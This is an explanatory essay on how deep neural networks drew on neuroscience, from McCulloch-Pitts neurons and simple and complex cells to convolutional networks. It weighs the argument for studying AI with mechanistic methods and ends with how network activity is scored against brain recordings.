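# Deep neural networks and the brain: biological origins, parallels in categorisation, and the case for studying AI with neuroscience methods

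## The argument from brains to AI, and the terms it uses

Deep neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. They recognise faces, help to steer self-driving cars, and translate and generate text. Engineers can read every number inside such a network and still not know why it gave a photograph a particular label. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to find out, and several philosophers of science have urged it to borrow methods from biology and neuroscience. They argue this partly on the grounds that deep networks are somewhat brain-like. The networks' designers took ideas from the brain, and the trained networks appear to sort images into categories much as brains do.

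Marcin Rabiza (2024) makes this argument briefly in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. Mechanistic explanation, which accounts for what a system does by finding its working parts and showing how they fit together, is especially common in neuroscience. Deep networks were inspired by biology and have "certain computational parallels to the brain's processes", for which Rabiza cites Schyns, Snoek and Daube (2022). He therefore concludes that applying mechanistic principles to opaque AI systems "holds considerable promise". His introduction is more cautious. It argues from the biological inspiration alone that there is "no principled reason" why an approach that served biology, neuroscience and cognitive science so well could not be as fruitful in XAI. Rabiza published the final version in 2026 as a chapter in a Springer collection on the philosophy of AI.

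He does not set the reasoning out as a formal argument. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. The design of deep networks came from the brain (descent).
2. Trained networks resemble the brain when they categorise things (similarity).
3. Mechanistic methods have worked in neuroscience.
4. A method that works on one system is plausible for another system like it.

The conclusion is that mechanistic methods are plausible for AI.

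Premises 1 and 2 are each meant to establish the likeness that premise 4 requires, but either could be true without the other. A network whose design came from the brain could work quite differently after training. A network without that origin could still resemble the brain, as two solutions to the same problem sometimes resemble each other. Premise 2 is narrower than Rabiza's phrase about computational parallels. It is limited to categorisation because the article he cites compares brains with networks on that task.

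### Deep networks

Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, define a deep network by its parts and its history: artificial neurons in several layers between input and output, with weighted connections that come from training on data. The artificial neurons are better called units, to keep them apart from the biological cells. Each does a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies every number it receives (x) by a weight (w), adds up the results together with a constant (b), and in many networks passes the sum on only if it is positive:

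output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a unit takes input from three neighbouring pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and has weights of −1, 0 and 1 and a constant of 0. A patch that runs black, black, white gives an output of 1. A plain white patch gives −1 + 0 + 1, which is 0. A patch that runs white, black, black gives −1, which the unit turns into 0. Of these three patches, the unit responds only to the one with an edge whose bright side is on the right.

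A convolutional network, the kind engineers have mainly used for images, slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole picture to produce a map of where a particular kind of edge appears. Other filters produce other maps. A pooling step then shrinks the maps by merging neighbouring outputs. The next layer takes the smaller maps as its input, so its units can respond to combinations of edges, and units in later layers can respond to curves and whole shapes. Finally, the network converts its raw scores into a probability for each possible label.

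A neural network learns its weights during training. It receives an image with a known label, an algorithm compares its output with that label, and backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error and in which direction to adjust it. Repeated over a large dataset, these adjustments produce a network that performs the task. Engineers choose the number of layers, the number of units in each and the learning rule beforehand, but Kästner and Crook (2024) point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that programmers do not usually anticipate what the units will come to do. People therefore have to discover a trained network's internal organisation, which is what makes the comparison with biology tempting.

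### Categorisation and the ventral stream

To categorise is to map varied inputs onto classes that guide behaviour. The same input can belong to several classes at once, depending on what the observer wants to know. *Different computations over the same inputs produce selective behavior* gives the example of a person who, shown a face, uses the smiling mouth to answer "happy" and the wrinkles on the forehead to answer "45 years of age". Two observers might also use different features to give the same answer, which matters a good deal for premise 2.

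Primates recognise objects largely with the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that runs from V1, at the back of the brain, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) credit activity in the inferior temporal cortex with the primate's ability to recognise a kind of object from a brief glimpse, even as the particular example varies. Deep neural networks are also sequences of stages, and modellers commonly pair their early layers with early visual areas and their late layers with late ones.

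Some resemblance between deep neural networks and the brain is now a standard finding. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) notes that many models trained on natural images develop representations like those of the human brain, but that the causes are poorly understood. The kind of resemblance is much less settled. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* warns that a network can match human accuracy without processing images in a similar way. Predicting brain activity is a stricter test, but it may not be strict enough. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* acknowledges that networks predicted behaviour and brain responses to new images better than any other model had, but calls these "surface similarities". Real photographs contain many features that vary together,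 so a network could predict the brain's response while relying on a much simpler feature that happens to accompany the one the brain uses.

The article by Schyns and his co-authors is an awkward citation for premise 2 because it is an opinion piece proposing how to find out whether the parallels are real. According to the accompanying press release, University of Glasgow's *Researchers propose a roadmap to understand whether AI models and the human* (2022), researchers must first show that brain and network recognise a thing from the same features, and then that they process those features by the same steps. Schyns explains there that the aim is to avoid having only "the illusion that the system is working". The article's main figure, reproduced in Medical Xpress' *Deep neural networks have become increasingly powerful in everyday real-world applications* (2022), shows three degrees of similarity: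 the same responses, the same features behind the responses, and the same algorithm. The article accepts that networks have a brain-inspired hierarchy and often behave as people do, and Rabiza's word "certain" leaves room for a limited claim. But his "computational parallels" sound like the third degree, which the article treats as still to be established.

### Mechanisms, and how researchers find them

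Of the many definitions of a mechanism that philosophers have offered, a well-known early one comes from Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking About Mechanisms*, which described entities and activities organised to produce regular changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) now favours a "minimal" definition that doesn't require regularity: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. In the greenhouse effect, one of its examples, the parts are the sun, the Earth and the atmosphere, which radiate, re-radiate and trap heat. The atmosphere has to surround the Earth for this to warm it. In neuroscience, Colaço and colleagues give the example of the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, which scientists explain by describing how current flows through channels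 in the cell's membrane.

The methods in premise 3 are ways to find such parts without a blueprint. The first two are prominent in this literature largely because of Bechtel and Richardson's book *Discovering Complexity* (1993).

Decomposition means dividing what a system does into smaller tasks. Rabiza gives the example of face recognition, which a researcher might divide into recognising eyes, ears and noses.

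Localisation assigns each job to the part of the system that carries it out. This can fail, because the researcher has to show that something in the system performs the job.

In recomposition, researchers put the parts back together, usually as a mathematical or computational model, to see whether they produce the original behaviour. Rabiza treats this step as optional, but it is a good check on the other two steps. If the rebuilt system behaves differently, the researcher has missed a part or misunderstood a part's role.

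When researchers apply this programme to trained networks it goes by the name of mechanistic interpretability.

Rabiza calls the mechanistic approach dominant and highly successful in neuroscience. Colaço and colleagues say more cautiously that many explanations in neuroscience, though not necessarily all, are of this causal kind. Some philosophers hold that others describe constraints on a system's shape or dynamics and leave out the causal detail. Premise 3 holds on either view, since it requires only that the methods have often worked. The difference in scale is a more serious concern. The action potential occurs in a single cell, whereas the resemblance in premise 2 is in how a whole chain of brain areas turns an image into a category, and researchers still dispute the explanation of that process. Some neuroscientists offer deep networks as models of the ventral stream, and Colaço and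 colleagues wrote their paper because researchers could not agree on whether those models explain it or only predict its activity.

That dispute is about whether a network can explain the brain, while Rabiza's argument is about whether methods developed on the brain can explain a network. The two questions are easy to confuse because both involve the same resemblance between networks and brains. A model that explains the ventral stream has to be accurate about whichever features of the stream its makers say it captures, but a neuroscience method applied to AI may need much less resemblance than that.

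An orthodox mechanist could deny that a deep network is a mechanism at all. On a demanding account, a mechanistic explanation must specify every causally relevant part, including the physical ones, but a network is normally a set of matrix calculations running on general-purpose hardware, with no physical component that corresponds to a given unit. Rabiza concedes that networks are not causally complete enough to count as typical mechanisms. He calls the analyses they permit "mechanism sketches", Piccinini and Craver's term for explanations that leave out some structural detail. He argues that a sketch is usually enough because the hardware seldom affects whether an algorithm's decision is correct, though it can, for example when a processor is too slow for the image recognition in a self-driving car. He also compares networks with Turing machines, which are idealised computers defined mathematically,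 but which people still explain by describing their parts and what those parts do.

This reply seems sufficient here, because the argument is about methods. Those methods require parts that a researcher can identify, change and observe, and a program provides such parts more readily than living tissue does. The minimal definition also helps, since its terms can be read loosely or strictly as needed.

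### What "plausible" commits one to

Premise 4 makes this an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: a source S is similar to a target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. Here the source is the brain, the target is a trained network, and Q is that it can be understood using mechanistic methods. The conclusion of such an argument never follows with certainty, and according to the entry, nobody has yet found an acceptable formal rule for drawing one.

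"Plausible" can mean that a conclusion has some probability, which each relevant resemblance raises a little, or that an idea has passed a first screening and deserves a proper test, without a probability assigned to it. Rabiza's wording ("promise", "no principled reason") fits the second meaning better. Benjamin Franklin reasoned this way in 1749, when he listed a dozen properties that lightning shared with the electrical fluid of the laboratory, noted that pointed metal attracted the fluid, and asked whether it would attract lightning too. He ended with "Let the experiment be made." Similarly, someone who accepts the argument from brains to AI agrees only that the methods are worth trying on networks. The premises don't show that the methods will succeed there, or that they will do better than methods that didn't come from biology.

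Besides the analogy with the brain, Rabiza describes cases in which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic broke parts of trained networks down into their components. These cases are a different kind of evidence, because once a method has explained part of a network, the reason to use it no longer depends on the network resembling a brain.

The analogy depends on which resemblances are relevant, so counting similarities and differences does not settle whether it holds. The entry illustrates this with an absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, are relations with the same logical properties, but swans of the same colour gathering in groups gives no reason to expect congruent lines to do so. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* says that the differences between artificial networks and brains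 far outnumber the similarities, and mentions that neurons communicate in spikes while artificial units pass on graded values. Whether that difference weakens Rabiza's argument depends on whether spikes have anything to do with the success of mechanistic methods on brains.

The philosopher Mary Hesse held that an argument by analogy requires the shared features to be causally connected, in the source (here, the brain), to the feature one hopes to carry over. Her condition is probably too strict in general, since it would exclude analogies in mathematics, but it is useful here. Mechanistic methods presumably work on brains because brains have parts with distinct functions, which an experimenter can disturb and record from. The biological origins of neural networks support using these methods on AI only to the extent that engineers built in the organisation of the visual cortex that they had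 read about, and training preserved it.

An analogy can also mislead the people who work from it. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms were something like tuning forks, so they searched the lines in atomic spectra for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. The analogy was wrong, and quantum theory later explained the lines. Rabiza reports that the single unit is often not the natural part of a network to study, though a researcher who takes the likeness between networks and brains literally might expect it to be, as the counterpart of the nerve cell. A unit's arithmetic is simple, but its contribution to what the network does is hard to identify in isolation. Researchers have had more success studying circuits of connected units and patterns of activity across many units.

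## What deep networks took from the brain, and how they differ from it

Only part of the design of deep networks came from the brain. The unit that adds up its inputs, the layers of local feature detectors and the pooling step all go back to research on nerve cells. The weights determine what a trained network responds to, but the algorithm that sets them came from elsewhere.

### The threshold neuron and the perceptron

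A nerve cell either fires or doesn't. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, saw that one could therefore treat its activity as a statement that is either true or false. In modern notation, their model neuron fires when

n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + … + nₚxₚ > θ

and no inhibitory input is active. Each x is 1 if a particular input neuron fired one time step earlier and 0 if it did not. Each n is the number of synapses, or junctions, from that neuron, and θ is the threshold.

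Suppose the threshold θ is 1. If neurons A and B each have one excitatory synapse onto the model neuron, both have to fire to exceed the threshold, so the model neuron computes "A and B". If they have two synapses each, either is enough, which gives "A or B". Two excitatory synapses from A and an inhibitory one from B give "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of such neurons can compute any finite logical combination of earlier inputs, as long as the combination is false when all the inputs are silent.

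The modern unit keeps the weighted sum and the threshold, with the constant b replacing −θ. But synapse counts have become weights that can take any value, inhibition is now a negative weight instead of a veto, and the output is usually a graded number. The veto was not essential, since the 1943 paper proves that a net in which inhibition only raises the threshold can do whatever a net with an absolute veto can do, apart from differences in timing.

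These nets did not learn, because one of the paper's five physical assumptions is that a net's structure does not change over time. McCulloch and Pitts knew that experience changes real nervous systems. To handle this, they substituted a fictitious net with fixed connections that behaves the same way, but warned that they did not regard this formal equivalence as a factual explanation.

In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) proposed a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine" that learns, partly because he thought the logical models required connections too precise for a real brain. Light falls on a "retina" of sensory points, each of which is on or off. An association unit receives connections from points scattered at random over the retina, adds up the excitatory and inhibitory impulses, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The association units feed competing response units, and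 the one with the stronger input suppresses the other. Each association unit also has a "value" that sets how effective its impulses are. In the simplest version, a unit gains value whenever it is active, which makes the same picture more likely to produce the same response again.

Rosenblatt had biological reasons for some of this. He assumed, for example, that the most important networks in a newborn brain are largely random. But his stated aim was to illustrate "fundamental properties of intelligent systems in general" without going too far into the often unknown details of particular organisms. *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists the perceptron among early models that strictly mimicked neural processes, which seems too strong.

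The simplest perceptron also had a practical weakness. It treated two pictures as similar if they covered the same area of the retina, so it could classify the same shape as a different thing when it appeared in a different place. The next idea borrowed from biology addressed this problem.

### Simple and complex cells

For *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in forty anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen. They mapped each cell's receptive field, the region of the retina where light could affect the cell's firing.

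They classified 233 of 303 cells as simple. A simple cell's receptive field is divided by straight boundaries into areas where light excites the cell and areas where light inhibits it. Some of these cells responded best to a narrow slit of light, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Others had just one excitatory and one inhibitory area, side by side, and responded best to an edge between light and dark that fell exactly on the boundary.

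The remaining 70 cells were complex. They also preferred a particular orientation, but the line or edge could fall almost anywhere within a much wider field. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives its input from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation and have slightly different positions. An edge anywhere in the wider field would excite at least one of them, and that would excite the complex cell.

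In a small example of this arrangement, a network slides the edge filter from the previous section (−1, 0, 1) along a row of eight pixels. The filter fits in six positions, so the map has six numbers. A pooling step then divides the map into two groups of three and keeps the largest number in each group.

| Row of pixels | Map from the filter | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
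| 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 |

Each number in the map behaves like a simple cell, since it depends on an edge of one kind at one place. Each pooled number behaves more like a complex cell. The edge moves by one pixel between the first two rows, which changes the map but not the pooled output. This tolerance to movement is limited, because in the third row the edge has moved again and straddles the two groups, and the pooled output changes too. Real networks repeat the two operations over many layers, and the tolerance grows each time.

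Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex*, found simple and complex cells in monkeys with properties very similar to those in cats, though with smaller receptive fields on average. The connections between these cells are less certain than their existence. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel could not trace a cortical cell's inputs one by one with the available techniques, so they inferred the connections from the shapes of the receptive fields and called their diagrams "obviously tentative". Of the 233 cells they classed as simple, they had studied 117 mainly with moving stimuli, and they cautioned that some of these might prove complex on closer study.

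### The neocognitron

Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, turned the tentative diagram into a working program. He called the two kinds of unit S-cells and C-cells, after simple and complex cells, and stacked them in alternating layers. A picture passes through the network in this order:

1. The input layer is a grid of 16 by 16 light receptors.
2. The first S-layer contains 24 "cell-planes". All the S-cells in a plane look for the same feature, each in its own patch of 5 by 5 receptors. One plane might respond to a peak like the top of the letter A.
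3. The first C-layer also has 24 planes. Each C-cell takes its input from a small patch of S-cells in one plane and responds strongly if at least one of them does, so the exact position of the peak matters less. The grid in each plane shrinks to 10 by 10.
4. The second S-layer takes input from all 24 C-planes together. An S-cell here can respond to a combination, such as a peak above two junctions where the crossbar of an A meets its sides, provided the parts are in roughly the right arrangement.
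5. The network repeats the pair of steps until, in the last C-layer, each plane has only one cell, and that cell's receptive field covers the whole picture.

An S-cell does more than add up its inputs. A companion inhibitory cell measures the overall activity in the patch, and the S-cell's output is roughly proportional to

(1 + excitation) / (1 + inhibition) − 1

with negative values set to 0. With an excitation of 3 and an inhibition of 1 the formula gives 1, and with both at 3 it gives 0. A patch full of irrelevant marks therefore fails to activate the cell, even if the right feature is somewhere among them.

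The network learned without labels. Whenever a pattern appeared, S-cells that received input from the same small area competed, and each plane ended up with at most one winner. The winner strengthened its connections from the active inputs, and every other cell in its plane received the same change. Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each, in random positions. After training, each digit activated a single cell in the last layer that responded to no other digit, even when he moved the digits or distorted them slightly. The network could learn ten digits only with carefully adjusted settings. Fukushima attributed this to having too few cell-planes, but his computer lacked the memory to test more.

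The neocognitron is the clearest case of a network design taken from the brain, but what Fukushima copied was partly a hypothesis. He acknowledged that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", since some complex cells receive direct input from the lateral geniculate body, the relay station between the eye and the cortex. He kept the hierarchy because it might still describe the main flow of information. He also extended it beyond the cells that Hubel and Wiesel had described, up to cells that respond to a single pattern wherever it appears, based on some recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. If the brain turns out to be organised differently at those higher stages, the neocognitron will have a structure that the brain lacks.

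### The convolutional network

The convolutional network keeps the neocognitron's local receptive fields and feature maps but learns by backpropagation. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989) describes a network that took a 16 by 16 pixel image of a digit and had ten output units, one for each digit. During training, the target was +1 for the correct unit and −1 for the other nine. Backpropagation set all the connections, whereas in earlier work on the same problem engineers had chosen the weights of the first few layers by hand.

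By this stage, the designers could justify their borrowed features on engineering grounds. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio explain shared filters by pointing out that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere in it, which is an argument that requires no knowledge of the visual cortex.

Chen and colleagues describe a general shift in how AI research has used neuroscience. At first, neuroscience guided the design of AI models. Engineers then turned to mathematical methods that worked better, including backpropagation, which according to the review had no prior neurobiological relevance. Later, researchers returned to neuroscience to evaluate finished models by comparing them with recordings from the brain.

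Chen and colleagues also count the function max(0, x) among the engineering improvements, since it replaced an older, biologically inspired S-shaped function. But Fukushima's S-cells already used the same cut-off at zero, because their outputs stood for firing rates, which cannot be negative. The same idea can be adopted for biological reasons in one model and purely practical reasons in another, and the finished networks will look the same.

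### Backpropagation and the weight transport problem

The largest gap between networks and brains is in how they learn. Consider a chain of two connections, in which an input x produces a hidden value h = w₁x, and h produces an output y = w₂h. Let t be the target and E = ½(y − t)² the error. Backpropagation calculates how the error depends on each weight:

∂E/∂w₂ = (y − t) · h

∂E/∂w₁ = (y − t) · w₂ · x

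The first formula uses only the error at the output and quantities found at the connection itself. The second also contains w₂, the strength of a later connection. With x = 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and a target of 2, the output is 1, which is too low, so w₁ should increase. If w₂ were −2, the output would also be too low, but w₁ would have to decrease. The early connection therefore cannot adjust in the right direction without information about the later one.

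A computer looks up w₂ in memory. A synapse carries signals in one direction, so a brain that used this algorithm would seem to need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that always match the forward ones. The weight transport problem is that nobody has found a process that would keep the two sets matched.

The best-known reply is that the backward weights need not match the forward ones exactly. A method called feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights. This works surprisingly well on simple tasks because the forward weights gradually align with the random ones, though it has tended to do worse than backpropagation on difficult image tasks. It shows that a brain could get some of the benefit of backpropagation without copying weights, but it doesn't show that any brain does so.

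In *Semantic representations emerge in biologically inspired ensembles of cross-supervising neural networks*, Urbach and Schneidman (2025) instead change where the teaching signal comes from. They train a group of small networks side by side, each of which sees a different part of the same image. The training rewards the networks for giving similar outputs to the same image and different outputs to different images, so each network's teaching signal comes from the others and not from outside the group. This removes one biologically implausible feature, but each network in the main image experiments still has three hidden layers and learns by gradient descent. Errors therefore still travel back through those layers in the usual way, and although the path is shorter, the weight transport problem remains. The method also compares each image with the others in the same batch, and Urbach and Schneidman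 count the need for such contrasting examples as a biological weakness of earlier methods.

Some simpler learning rules use only local information. The most famous is Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active together. According to Chen and colleagues, it performs poorly in AI because it doesn't account for how a connection affects the network's final output. Backpropagation does account for this effect, which makes it useful but also hard to carry out with real synapses.

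### Filters shared across positions

Fukushima's first S-layer has 16 × 16 × 24 = 6,144 S-cells, each with 25 excitatory inputs. If every cell had its own weights, the network would have to learn 153,600 of them. Because the cells in each of the 24 planes share the same weights, it has to learn only 24 × 25 = 600. Convolutional networks reduce the number of weights to learn in the same way.

Brains have no obvious way to do this, because a synapse that changes in one part of the cortex does not pass on the change to its counterparts elsewhere. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses develop under such a constraint, or how they might. As indirect support, he cited regeneration experiments in adult fish and amphibians. After the animals lost half the tectum, a visual area of the brain, the whole retina formed an orderly, compressed map on the remaining half. This shows that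 nerve fibres can arrange themselves systematically, but not that synapses copy each other's strengths.

A better reply is that the brain may reach a similar result without sharing weights. Edges look much the same across a scene, so cells that learn separately could still develop similar filters. Hubel and Wiesel found that the cortex represents each small region of the visual field many times, once for each orientation, which is roughly what a set of shared filters produces. Urbach and Schneidman's artificial networks also support this reply. They share no weights, and each typically receives a fixed 10% of the pixels, yet a simple classifier can identify an image's class from their outputs about as accurately as from those of the same kind of network trained with labels.

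Even if the reply is right, a standard convolutional network still differs from the cortex in that it processes every position in the same way. The cortex devotes far more of its area to the centre of gaze, where receptive fields are smaller.

### Spikes, timing and feedback

McCulloch and Pitts's model neurons fired in discrete spikes, one time step after their inputs. Fukushima replaced the spikes with numbers that stood for the rate of firing, and convolutional networks have used graded values ever since. Whether this loses anything important depends on how much information a brain carries in the timing of single spikes rather than in their average rate. The rate may be enough for recognising a still photograph. Engineers can also build networks that communicate in spikes, but these are harder to train and few practical systems use them.

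Leaving out time is probably the bigger omission. A network that receives one photograph at a time has no movement to detect, whereas many of the cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded responded vigorously to movement, and some responded to movement in only one of two opposite directions. On several occasions they recorded two cells together, one of which responded only to slow movement, at 1 degree per second or less, and the other only to movement at 10 degrees per second or more.

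McCulloch and Pitts gave an example in which the same receptor can contribute to either of two sensations, depending on how long it stays active. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can produce a sensation of heat, while longer contact feels only cold. In their model, the "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active both one and two steps earlier. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one step earlier, or if the cold receptor was active three steps earlier but not two steps earlier.

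In the brain, later visual areas send many connections back to earlier ones, and cells within an area influence each other. Rosenblatt's perceptron also had feedback, from its response units, and McCulloch and Pitts analysed nets with loops, in which activity can circulate indefinitely and so preserve a trace of events long past. But the neocognitron of 1980 and the standard convolutional network pass information only from input to output.

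Recurrent networks restore the loops, so a layer receives its own earlier output, or that of a later layer, and processes the same image over several steps. Leaving out the loops may also matter less than it appears, because running a recurrent network for ten steps is the same calculation as running a network without loops that has ten copies of its layers, each with the same weights. A very deep one-way network could therefore use successive layers to do some of what the brain does by using the same areas repeatedly. This would explain why the network gives similar answers, though a researcher who looked inside would find the steps in different places.

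### The complexity of a single neuron

Neurons do more than the simple arithmetic of a unit. McCulloch and Pitts already knew that a neuron cannot fire again for a short time after firing, and that its threshold then changes depending on its recent activity and on chemical conditions. Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, can also combine some signals locally before they reach the cell body.

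The 1943 paper also contains the strongest reply. A simple neuron with loops of other simple neurons attached can behave like a neuron that becomes harder to excite after firing. Chains of delaying neurons can reproduce the behaviour of a neuron that adds up inputs from different moments, by making those inputs arrive together. In general, several simple elements can stand in for one complicated element. This suggests that simple units don't limit what a large network can do. But their simplicity does count against matching each unit to one neuron, because the proper counterpart of a single neuron could be a small group of units.

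### The amount and kind of training data

Fukushima's first experiment used a hundred presentations of five digits. Modern image networks have typically learned from a million or more photographs, often labelled, going through the whole set many times. Children also see an enormous amount, so it is hard to say whether a child or a network gets more data, but the kind of data differs more clearly. A child sees a continuous scene that changes as she moves, and people only occasionally name an object in it. She also has two eyes, and Hubel and Wiesel found that 84% of the cells they studied in the cat responded to both eyes.

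The main reply to the point about labels is self-supervised training, in which a network learns from a task that the data themselves supply, such as recognising that two altered images came from the same original. Results from before 2025 had already made labels look less essential. Chen and colleagues report a speech-recognition model that learned mostly from unlabelled recordings and, with ten minutes of labelled speech, rivalled the best model trained on 960 labelled hours. They also cite work in which unsupervised networks predicted ventral-stream activity as well as the best supervised ones.

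Urbach and Schneidman go further by training networks without labels, shared weights or full views of the image. Their experiment is small by current standards. It used 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes, cropped to centre the object, and the networks went through their training images a thousand times with random flips, rotations and enlargements. After training, a simple classifier using one network's output was about 12% more accurate than one using an untrained network's output. This is good evidence that a network can learn useful categories without being told what they are, but much weaker evidence about whether it could learn them from the kind of experience a child has.

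### What a shared origin can show

Biologists distinguish two reasons why living things resemble each other. A bat's wing and a human hand contain corresponding bones because bats and humans inherited them from a common ancestor. Bird and insect wings are similar because of convergence, meaning that they evolved separately to solve the same problem.

Inspiration differs from both because an engineer builds one system from a description of another. Only what is in the description, including any mistakes, can carry over, and the engineer can leave out whatever is inconvenient. "Descent" is therefore a slightly misleading name for premise 1. Animals inherit a working body plan whether or not anyone understands it, while Fukushima could take from the cortex only what physiologists had described.

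LeCun (2016), in slides for his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, makes a related point with aeroplanes. They were inspired by birds and fly by the same basic principles, but they have no feathers and do not flap their wings. With aerodynamics, people could work out which features of a bird were essential to flight. LeCun asks what the equivalent of aerodynamics would be for intelligence. Until there is an agreed answer, a feature's origin in the brain does not show that it is essential to intelligence.

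Most deep networks resemble the brain partly because engineers borrowed ideas from neuroscience, and possibly also because training led to similar solutions. The 1989 digit network took its layers and small receptive fields from the tradition that began with Hubel and Wiesel, but learned its filters in training. If some of those filters resemble simple cells, the engineers did not copy that resemblance directly, but they made it more likely, because a unit that receives input from only a small patch of the image can detect little except edges and other local features. Testing a network before training can help separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. In Urbach and Schneidman's experiment, a classifier that worked from the outputs of untrained networks was right about 30% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. So some of a trained network's ability, and perhaps some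 of its likeness to a brain, comes from its architecture rather than from learning.

A shared origin is weak evidence about the rest, because it stays the same whatever the network learns. Fukushima trained one version of the neocognitron on digits and another on the letters X, Y, T and Z. Both had the same ancestry, and they ended up with detectors for different shapes. Similarly, a convolutional network that identifies horses by their outline and one that identifies them by the grass they stand on have an equally good claim to descend from the visual cortex. In terms of probability, what matters is the ratio

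P(brain-inspired design | brain-like features) / P(brain-inspired design | other features)

The further this ratio is above 1, the more a network's brain-inspired design should raise our confidence that it learned brain-like features. The ratio may be somewhat above 1, since local receptive fields encourage local detectors. But it cannot be far above 1 when nearly every network under discussion has the same brain-inspired design.

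Even if a deep network behaved exactly like the brain, the two could be wired differently. McCulloch and Pitts observed that for any function their nets can compute, indefinitely many differently wired nets can compute it too. They also noted that, under other assumptions about the skin's receptors, a different net would have produced the same illusion of heat.

This limits how much premise 1 supports Rabiza's argument. Origins are a fair guide to the parts that engineers deliberately built in, such as layers, local receptive fields and pooling. But nobody needs a neuroscience method to find those parts, because they are written in the program. XAI researchers want to discover what the units and circuits came to do during training, and the history provides almost no evidence about that. The history also mainly concerns convolutional networks. Transformers, the networks behind most current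 language models, came out of work on machine translation and have no comparable origin in the visual cortex.

Convergence would be a better basis for the analogy because it directly concerns what networks learn. Chen and colleagues think that highly accurate models may resemble the brain even though engineers developed them without reference to neuroscience. One possible explanation is the contravariance principle, the idea that a sufficiently hard task has few good solutions. But establishing such a resemblance requires measuring trained networks and brains on the same images.

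## How well networks predict brain responses

Researchers usually compare a trained network with a brain by showing both the same pictures and measuring how well the activity of one predicts the activity of the other. Predictive similarity is the degree to which a network's activity or output predicts brain responses or behaviour to the same inputs. The score depends on the brain area, the images and the statistical procedure as well as the network. Two procedures account for most of the published results.

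### Regression from units to recording sites

Researchers show n images to an animal or a person and record the responses at m places in the brain. In a monkey, these may be electrode sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). In a person, they are usually voxels, small blocks of tissue measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The researchers then run the same images through the network and record the activity of the d units in one layer. This gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per image. X has d columns, one per unit, and Y has m columns, one per recording site.

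Regression finds a set of weights W that turns the network's activity into a prediction of the brain's. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* uses a common version, ridge regression, which chooses W to minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. A layer often has more units than there are images, so a regression that minimised only this error could fit the recordings almost perfectly, including their noise. The second term discourages this by penalising large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

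Researchers test W on images they did not use to fit it. Cadieu and colleagues, for example, fitted the weights on 80% of their images, predicted the responses to the other 20%, and repeated this for ten random splits. The score for one site is the correlation r between the predicted and recorded responses, and the score for an area is usually the mean or median over its sites.

The score measures whether a weighted sum of the layer's units can extract the information at the site, so a layer can score highly even if no single unit behaves like a neuron. For example, if a site responds to faces, and the layer has no face unit but has ten units whose weighted sum separates faces from everything else, the regression will find that sum.

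### The noise ceiling

A neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears. No model given only the picture can predict this variation, or noise, so even a perfect model would score below 1. The best score possible given the noise is called the noise ceiling.

To estimate it, researchers show each image many times, divide the repeats at random into two halves, average each half and correlate the two averages. Each half contains only half the data, so the Spearman-Brown formula corrects the result upwards:

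reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.47, the reliability is 0.94/1.47, or 0.64, so 64% of the variance in the averaged responses is repeatable and the rest is noise.

If a network's predictions correlate with this site's responses at 0.6, the network explains 0.6², or 0.36, of the variance. Only 0.64 of the variance is explainable, so the normalised score is 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56.

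Some papers don't square the correlations, which makes the same data look better. The highest correlation a perfect model could reach here is √0.64 = 0.8, and 0.6/0.8 is 0.75. *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017) reports that a network's predictions for 355 V1 neurons had an average correlation of 0.56 with their firing rates. The maximum possible was 0.851, so the paper puts the network at 66% of the possible performance. Squaring both numbers first would give about 43%.

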